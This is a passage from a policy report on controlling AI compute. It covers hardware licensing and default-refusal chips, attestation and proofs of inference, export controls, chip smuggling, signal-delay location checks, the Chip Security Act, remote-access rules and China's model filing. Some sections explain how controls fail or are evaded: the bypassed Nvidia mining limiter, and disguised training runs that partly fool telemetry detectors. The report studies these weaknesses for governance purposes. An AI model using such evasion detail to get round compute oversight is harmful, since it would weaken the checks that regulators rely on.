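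Ansari thinks the single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but points out that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody had published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne offer rough guesses of the extra cost developers would tolerate: 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These figures are not estimates of what flexHEG would cost.

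### Locking up one model or refusing all the others

A flexHEG chip could protect an approved model or block unapproved ones, which are very different jobs. Petrie and colleagues call the first "controlled deployment". The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only chips on a list can decrypt them, which makes a copy of the encrypted file useless on any other machine. Before sending the key, the developer checks each chip's attestation to confirm that the required safeguards are running.

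Controlled deployment works even if only a few thousand chips in the world support it, because the weights are unreadable everywhere else. Developers also have a commercial reason to want it, since it would help protect closed weights, their most valuable property, from theft. It would also let a developer put a model on a customer's own machines without giving up the model's safeguards. But it does nothing about open-weight models, because people already have those weights in readable form.

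Blocking unapproved models would require a check on every chip that could run them. Chips would also have to refuse programs by default, because a chip can't distinguish harmful programs from others. When a neural network runs, the chip receives numbers and instructions to multiply and add them. If the weights are 2 and 1 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the chip computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. It would do the same calculation if 2 and 1 were prices and 3 and 4 were quantities on a shopping list.

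More information about the program would help only in some cases. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the two uses differ only in what happens after the result leaves the chip. They conclude that flexHEG can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computation differs.

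Checking the signature on a program wouldn't be enough either. A general program for running language models will run whatever weights the user supplies, so a chip that approved the program would still accept an altered model. The chip would have to approve the weights as well. That means refusing any large table of numbers that nobody has signed, including those that climate researchers and engineers load onto GPUs. This is the technical reason why refusing bad models tends to turn into refusing everything unapproved.

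Many designers of these mechanisms don't propose to go that far. O'Gara and colleagues say that focusing on the few developers of the most advanced systems is more feasible and more desirable than focusing on the many smaller users of AI hardware. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for those chips would leave nearly all other computing alone, including the personal computers and gaming cards that can run smaller models.

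### Free small-scale use and permanent approvals

Petrie and colleagues suggest a set of basic rules that would apply whenever a chip's licence or full rules expired. They compare these basic rules to a bill of rights because they would guarantee some uses of the chip whatever the licensing authority decided.

One rule would allow any work on a small group of chips with slow links to the outside, on the grounds that such a group is too small to do anything highly dangerous. Petrie and colleagues concede that some small computations might be dangerous, but they consider restrictions at that scale "largely futile" because a determined person can always find a few unrestricted chips. The exemption would spare universities, small companies and hobbyists much trouble.

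The exemption would also defeat much of the purpose of default refusal, which is most clearly useful against altered and private models on people's own machines. A 100-gigabyte model fits in the memory of two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so if the exemption covered groups of even two such chips, anyone could run an altered model of that size without approval. Lowering the exemption to a single chip would help against the larger models, until developers fit similar abilities into smaller ones.

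The basic rules could also irrevocably allow some workloads. An authority would sign a model together with specific safeguards, and chips would run that combination even without a licence. If the authority signed the most popular models, most chips that only run models could operate under the basic rules, and mainly developers would need licences. This would greatly reduce the everyday burden of having chips refuse work by default.

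But nobody could withdraw such an approval. If researchers discovered three years later that a signed model could help people make a weapon, every chip would still accept it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and add that mistakes in the basic rules would also be hard to repair, because nobody could reliably force users to update them. Approvals that expire would let the authority correct a mistaken approval, but would also let it switch off a model for bad reasons.

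### Signed code inside an AI laboratory

Default refusal looks much more practical in a single building whose owner wants it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, is for laboratories that need protection from the most capable foreign intelligence services. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which the non-profit group behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029.

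Under the draft, AI chips would run only signed code in Weight Enclaves, the most protected areas, where the laboratory trains and runs its most sensitive models. The chips would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and would check signatures on the small programs that carry out each step of the work. All code would have to pass testing before anyone signed it. Approved programs might still leak data when combined, so the laboratory would also have to control the order in which they ran or use only programs it had verified against such leaks.

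This is feasible because the enclaves hold minimal software, the laboratory decides what to sign, and staff who need a new program can ask a colleague to test it. Even so, the draft does not apply the rule to much of the laboratory's work. AI models would run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. If a well-funded laboratory needs somewhere to try unapproved code, the rest of the world's programmers presumably would too.

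The SL5 rule also serves a different purpose from a law requiring chips to refuse unapproved work by default. The laboratory signs its own code to protect its weights from thieves and saboteurs. An outside authority enforcing such a law would be trying to restrict the chip's owner, who might disagree with the authority and would have the chip, the building and plenty of time to try to bypass the restriction.

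### Attestation and cryptographic proof

An authority might want evidence of which model a company is running, as well as which firmware. Attestation could provide it quickly, because a chip can sign a statement in a moment. But the statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produced it, so anyone who accepts it is relying on the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Researchers have already carried out successful physical attacks on the attestation in current commercial hardware.

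Cryptographic proofs of inference avoid this dependence on the chip. The company publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, its computers produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint generated the answer from the given input, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof, usually within milliseconds or seconds. These proofs differ from those in proof-carrying code, which show that a program obeys a rule.

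Producing these proofs is still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems and measures several of them. One system took 803 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 0.39 seconds per token. Another system, which proves whole answers, processed 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer takes almost three minutes.

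In tests by Xia and colleagues, proving one layer of a model with 7 billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. At that rate, a company that proved every answer would need hundreds of GPUs making proofs for each GPU answering users. Proving might quickly become faster, however. A vendor's blog post that had not been peer-reviewed reports proofs at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, which would be fast enough for conversation.

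Companies could spend less on proofs by proving only a random sample of answers. Suppose a company used an unapproved model for 1 per cent of its answers and inspectors demanded proofs for 500 answers at random. The chance that all 500 came from the approved model would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the inspectors would almost certainly detect the unapproved model. For this to work, the company would have to commit to its records before learning which answers the inspectors would choose.

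A correct proof shows that a particular model ran, but not that the model is safe or that it did as much computing as its size suggests. It also can't stop anyone from running the model, because it becomes available only afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest linking evidence to enforcement by giving owners their next licence only if auditors have seen evidence that earlier work followed the rules. That could work for a company with staff, records and a long-term need for its chips, but someone planning a single attack might not need another licence.

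### Readiness in 2026

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware in April 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear way to build it. The ratings for the mechanisms in this section were:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
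|---|---|
| Attestation based on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation strong enough for use against states with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Limits on fast links built into the chip, as in the fixed set | Speculative |

The mechanisms Ansari considers deployable now include export controls and cloud providers' ability to turn customers away, but none would make a chip refuse a program. The one-year estimate for licences in firmware is more optimistic, partly because it is for a minimal design that uses existing security features and partly because Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed.

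Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that fully implementing on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by 4 years of roll-out. If the leading chip companies started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne use a different method and reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones.

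In that calculation, old chips count as "displaced" when they are no longer useful for developing the most advanced AI, even though they can still run models. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the control, the old chips would provide only one-sixteenth of the total after four years. But a million old chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could still run 500,000 copies of a 100-gigabyte model. The roll-out estimates are therefore reasonable for controls on training but much too short for default refusal, which cannot take full effect until the old chips wear out or somebody collects them.

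Weaker protection could arrive sooner. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. It suggested first making devices tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks, and then making later generations fully tamper-proof. Ansari also favours tamper evidence for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspections. It suits a government or company that expects inspectors, but it wouldn't deter a terrorist group whose chips will never be inspected.

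### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to make its chips resist one kind of work. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people wanted them for mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners earned new coins by repeating a particular calculation. In February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a card that detected this calculation and ran it at about half speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia said a secure check between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that connects it to the computer) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

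The limit lasted about three weeks before Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it. In May 2021 the company introduced a stronger version on several other new cards. By August miners were getting about 70 per cent of full speed from them, and in May 2022 a free program restored full speed on most of the cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose, and Nvidia removed it from its drivers soon afterwards.

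Nvidia's task was in some ways easier than default refusal. It had to recognise only one well-known calculation and could let everything else through, whereas no such calculation identifies dangerous AI. Nvidia also needed only to make its cards less attractive to miners, so a partial, temporary limit could still be useful. But many miners had a direct financial reason to defeat the limit, and Nvidia was protecting the supply of gaming cards rather than public safety. Chips designed for the purpose from the start, with stronger security, could well do better.

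Each failure reached miners everywhere as a download, so most of them needed no skill to exploit it. For supporters of chip controls, this is the most worrying part of the episode. Petrie's blocks and the flexHEG enclosure would be a real improvement because physical attackers would have to start again with every chip. But mistakes in shared firmware and stolen licensing keys could still affect every chip at once.

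## Controlling who gets computing power

Governments are building controls over who can buy, hold or rent AI chips. In November 2026 the United States extended its export rules to computing power that foreign data centres rent out, and by early December Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips. None of these measures involves examining the AI system that a customer wants to run, and chips that block unapproved AI systems are years away at best.

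Controls on computing power depend on the third premise of the argument for default refusal, that everyone who would run a dangerous system needs infrastructure that a few parties control. How true this is depends largely on how many chips the person needs.

### From the factory to the data centre

As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres, the class that includes the leading AI chips, according to Ansari. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate this kind of manufacturing. A designer such as Nvidia typically sells the finished chips to a company that builds them into servers, which then go to a data centre.

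If the data centre is abroad, the seller may need an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. This depends on the chip's performance, the destination, and where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales.

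A licence covers the sale of chips but doesn't show where they go afterwards. A registry could do this by giving each chip a unique identifier and keeping a record of it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term. The small number of factories would make it easier for officials to register each chip before it left the plant. Chips sold before the registry started would be harder to add.

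A registry also needs checking, since owners could report that a chip is in a building it left months ago. Inspectors can visit data centres and count chips without new technology, but this is labour-intensive because each visit only establishes where the chips were that day, so the visits have to be repeated.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite the ban. The researcher Erich Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the chips usually reach a third country legally and then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips.

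Prosecutors allege similar or larger amounts. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, was indicted that month for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In November 2025, prosecutors had accused three Chinese nationals of moving chips through Thailand and Malaysia.

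In October, Nvidia said the chip diversion found by officials and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and other cases may be undiscovered. Even if Nvidia is right about China, the figures could still be alarming because a group needs only two data-centre GPUs to run one 100-gigabyte model, about one in 16,000 of the chips in the Financial Times investigation.

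Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's judgement that US export controls have been "mostly successful" at slowing the spread of the most advanced chips. That judgement concerns industrial quantities. Controls can keep a country short of chips for its largest projects even while thousands get through, and thousands would be plenty for most non-state rogue actors.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

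A location check could show that a chip has left the country where it should be. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to travel from the server to the chip and back. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, or 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would put the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. An inspector who wants proof should use the larger figure, because it holds whatever route the signal took.

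If the server is in Singapore and the owner claims that the chip is in Malaysia, a reply showing that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server is consistent with the claim. It also rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. But the reply doesn't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia, because parts of Thailand and Indonesia are also within 1,500 kilometres.

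Network congestion and the time a chip spends computing its signature make the chip seem further away than it is, never closer. If such delays account for 4 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond round trip, the chip is within 900 kilometres, but the server cannot determine this. A slow response therefore reveals little about the chip's location. A 30-millisecond round trip is compatible with any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, so the chip might be in Shanghai or in a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection.

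Using more servers locates the chip more precisely, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. Near a border, the servers have to be close to the chip. If the border is 150 kilometres from a server, only an answer within 1 millisecond shows that the chip is not on the other side. Ansari reports estimates by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the secure hardware this check requires, and researchers have demonstrated the method on it.

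The delay in a chip's response doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it. A chip in a Malaysian data centre responds with the same delay whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or renting it from Beijing. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so someone has to check in person. Even when officials find a clear violation, they cannot stop the chip remotely unless it also has something like an expiring licence.

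### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on AI chips that American companies export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Act on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, from Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0, though Bloomberg Government described a voice vote.

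The bill's main requirement is that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version he drafted in June for the House's defence bill, defines the term broadly enough to include four kinds of measure:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be;
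- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- checks of the chip's location against a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and its choice could vary by region and company. A data centre might therefore comply with a stocktake and a signed letter, without changing its chips.

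The deadlines in the June version run from the day the bill becomes law, except the last, which runs from the day Commerce completes an assessment:

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
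| 2 years, then every year for three years | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the basic requirement would apply by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. These deadlines are maximums, and Commerce could act faster. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the main deadline was 180 days in the 2025 bill, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both points follow from the wording.

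The June version does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to hardware for location checks. It covers only chips meant for data centres and exempts all chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security and left a serious gap that its other powers couldn't close. The June version allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry.

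The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

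Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's conduct since then is stronger evidence. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia can hardly argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring it of customers, though this doesn't show how well the tool would withstand a customer who wanted to deceive it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for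 providers that refuse to use the tool.

Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. In September, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the permitted options, Infobae reports. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the act in the final bill. Her sources described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. But as of 4 December,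 congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so details such as the deadlines could still differ from the June version.

Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That would give the government a way to stop a smuggled chip, but the licence would still be for the owner, not the AI system.

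### Two companion bills

Two related bills are in the same defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. It would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports and try to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

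The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron make some of the most important equipment. The administration would then have to apply US controls to sales by foreign companies. Those companies would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier draft banned outright.

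The MATCH Act's restrictions on chipmaking equipment also matter for deployment controls. Export licences, registries and location checks all work because so few companies can make advanced chips. If China or anyone else built a large independent supply, American officials would have no say over who bought those chips or what was inside them. Restricting the equipment is an attempt to delay that, but it may also encourage China to develop its own equipment sooner. It is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

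### Renting chips across a border

An export ban on chips has little effect if the banned customer can rent the same chips in a nearby country. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how the rules seemed to allow this. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. BIS now says the ban always covered renting.

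One such business is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. It is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in November after reports about his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the timing of the new rule on renting to the controversy.

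BIS released that rule on 16 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value. The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's figure of about 330 is for more advanced chips, which are each more than twice as powerful.

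The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unit, and it still applies after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Brazil needs a licence to start renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

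BIS may not have had the legal power to make all of this rule. It used to advise companies that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power, because the provider wasn't shipping anything. It had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that it thought it needed new authority. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raised these doubts on 18 November. A data centre that lost business could challenge the rule on those grounds. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act might give BIS some of the authority it may lack, depending on their final wording. Nvidia supports a law that would settle the question.

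### Know-your-customer checks

The new rule depends heavily on know-your-customer checks. Before selling, an exporter has to find out who will use the data centre and keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. WilmerHale explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. That gives the exporter a strong reason not to sell. In some cases the exporter also has to ask about the customers of the data centre's customers, because a permitted company might be training or running models for a restricted one.

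These checks mainly examine ownership, so a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners passes regardless of how it intends to use the chips. Proposals closer to default refusal would also require the provider to identify the people in charge of the project and ask what the computers are for. Banks do something similar with large transfers. Both banks and cloud providers can record a stated purpose much more easily than they can verify it.

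Providers could automate some of this work. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, suggest that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. If the threshold were a million chip-hours and a warning came at half of that, a customer running 1,000 chips around the clock would receive it after about 21 days. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data. But each provider can count only the hours on its own machines, so competitors would have to share records to find a customer's overall total.

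The United States came close to imposing a more general duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The November 2026 rule is much narrower. It concerns data centres abroad and customers connected to particular countries, so it does not require an American provider to check an American who rents chips in Virginia.

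Checking the people who use a model is harder than checking those who train one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that training customers are usually large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, whereas use of a model consists of a great many small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than recording who rented a thousand chips for a month.

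### What power and network readings reveal

A cloud provider can learn something about a customer's work without reading it, because training and other heavy computing leave patterns in electricity, memory and network use. Ansari reported in an April review that software trained on such data could identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguised their work.

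Two teams have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded about 1,400 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre hardware, using readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their detector distinguished training from everything else 98.2 per cent of the time. They then tested it on 20 families of disguise, training it each time on the other 19 so that it had never seen the one being tested. It caught 92.2 per cent of disguised runs on average, but only about 43 per cent in the most difficult family.

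Those readings come from the machine itself. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant can rely on them because it controls the machine, but an owner who wanted to deceive an inspector could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore measured the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 from outside. From five seconds of readings, their detector distinguished between training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three new disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under a fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they devised it after seeing what the detector had missed, so another new disguise might be harder to detect.

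The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a hidden project would need between 1.4 and 3.2 times as many chips to finish on schedule. An inspector would have to install the external probe in the operator's building and probably monitor it continuously. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on other chips.

False alarms would be a practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that wasn't training. Suppose a data centre's operator claims to run only finished models, but 100 of its 10,000 jobs are secretly training. The detector would catch about 99 of the 100, but it would also flag about 300 of the other 9,900, so only about one alert in four would be genuine. Investigators could manage that in one data centre, but across an entire industry they would have to question many more innocent customers.

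Good detectors would help most with the limits on training that Al Ramiah and colleagues favour, since inspectors could look for undeclared training runs. They would help much less with default refusal. Power measurements can distinguish training from use, but probably not an approved model from a copy without its safeguards, because the two do almost exactly the same arithmetic.

Electricity use is also less helpful for detecting small AI systems. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Two H100 chips running a finished model draw about 1.4 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles. Even at BLOOM's scale, meter readings alone cannot distinguish AI from a weather simulation.

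### Refusing a customer or a model

Cloud providers routinely suspend accounts, limit how many chips a customer gets and turn customers away. Chip suppliers can do the same. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the following month, the article reports. A supplier's decision can take effect in weeks, whereas the criminal investigation was still open at the end of 2026. But a refusal to sell covers only future sales, and Megaspeed kept the chips it had.

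A cloud provider can easily refuse a model that it runs itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer models that customers can use without handling the weights, and each company can choose not to offer a model or can withdraw it. Many customers instead rent a bare machine and load their own weights. Heim and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, judged that a provider could not verify such work in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Secure hardware is making verification without that access more feasible, but for now a provider that wanted to refuse every unapproved model would have to inspect its customers' files. Hospitals, banks and rival AI companies rent cloud computers partly because they expect their files to remain private.

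Involving a provider makes some controls harder to remove. Ansari's September paper finds that someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but that the provider's own controls, such as account limits, can survive. It also finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 mechanisms it reviews for governing the use of models. The mechanisms work well only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited or moderate abilities. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the system itself.

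### A small group and a state

The United States designed most of these controls with China in mind, and they suit that purpose much better than stopping a handful of people:

| Control | A small group renting a few chips | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Little effect if it rents in a permitted country | Slow large projects, though some chips leak through |
| Location checks | No effect, because the rented chips are where they should be | Reveal missing chips but cannot stop them |
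| The November 2026 rule on renting | No effect at this scale | Limits large rented clusters |
| Know-your-customer checks | Could expose a known suspect and leave a trail for police | Could expose the owner of a large rental, but do not cover the state's own machines |
| Workload classification | Unlikely to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one | Could reveal hidden training, if inspectors get access |
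| Cloud refusal | Stops a customer whom the provider has recognised as dangerous | Does not apply to the state's own data centres |

The limit in the November rule is a serious obstacle to training a leading model on rented chips, but it still allows a company to run many copies of a finished one. Its 12 million units are equivalent to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A Chinese company that rented just that much and used it at 40 per cent efficiency would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the Illinois law. The same company could use its 750 H100s to run 375 copies of a finished 100-gigabyte model without reaching the limit.

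A state can use chips that it bought before the controls, made itself or smuggled in, and it can run them in its own data centres without a cloud provider's approval. The controls can therefore make its largest projects slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it from running a model it already has. The delay may still be very valuable if other countries use the time well.

The small group needs little computing power. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting two H100s for 30 days costs $4,320, an ordinary expense for a start-up or a university department. The group needs no export licence and triggers no threshold. A careful identity check might deter some members or help the police find them afterwards, and a provider can refuse service the same day if intelligence services already know a suspect's name. These benefits are worthwhile, but they depend on somebody suspecting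 the group, and the group may also have a suitable machine of its own.

To train a large model, rogue actors would generally need infrastructure that a few parties control, because very few companies can supply ten thousand advanced chips. Running one copied model may take only two chips, which a great many companies can supply. Governments could lower the thresholds enough to catch a small group using two chips, but the checks would then also apply to most of the students, researchers and small businesses that rent GPUs, and providers would still have no good way to tell which customers were dangerous.

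## Approval laws, model repositories and app stores

A government can decide which AI products companies may offer the public even if it can't tell which customers renting two chips are dangerous. China has done this since August 2023. App stores and model repositories similarly decide what people can download, sometimes on a government's orders and sometimes under their own rules. All of these controls act on the AI system's supplier, so they work best when the user depends on that supplier every day.

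### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, officials apply that phrase to ordinary chatbots and image generators.

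The law says little about how filing works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. **Registration.** The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This is largely a formality.
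2. **Documents.** For a public-facing generative service, the company also submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. **Official tests.** The company opens accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch.
4. **Corrections.** If the answers don't satisfy the CAC, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, sometimes several times.
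5. **Filing.** The CAC accepts the filing and publishes it. Once the product is live, it must display the model's name and filing number.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, since officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline. However, the lawyers contradicted one another on some details and said the procedure kept changing. No company formally fails, because one whose model falls short can adjust it and try again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

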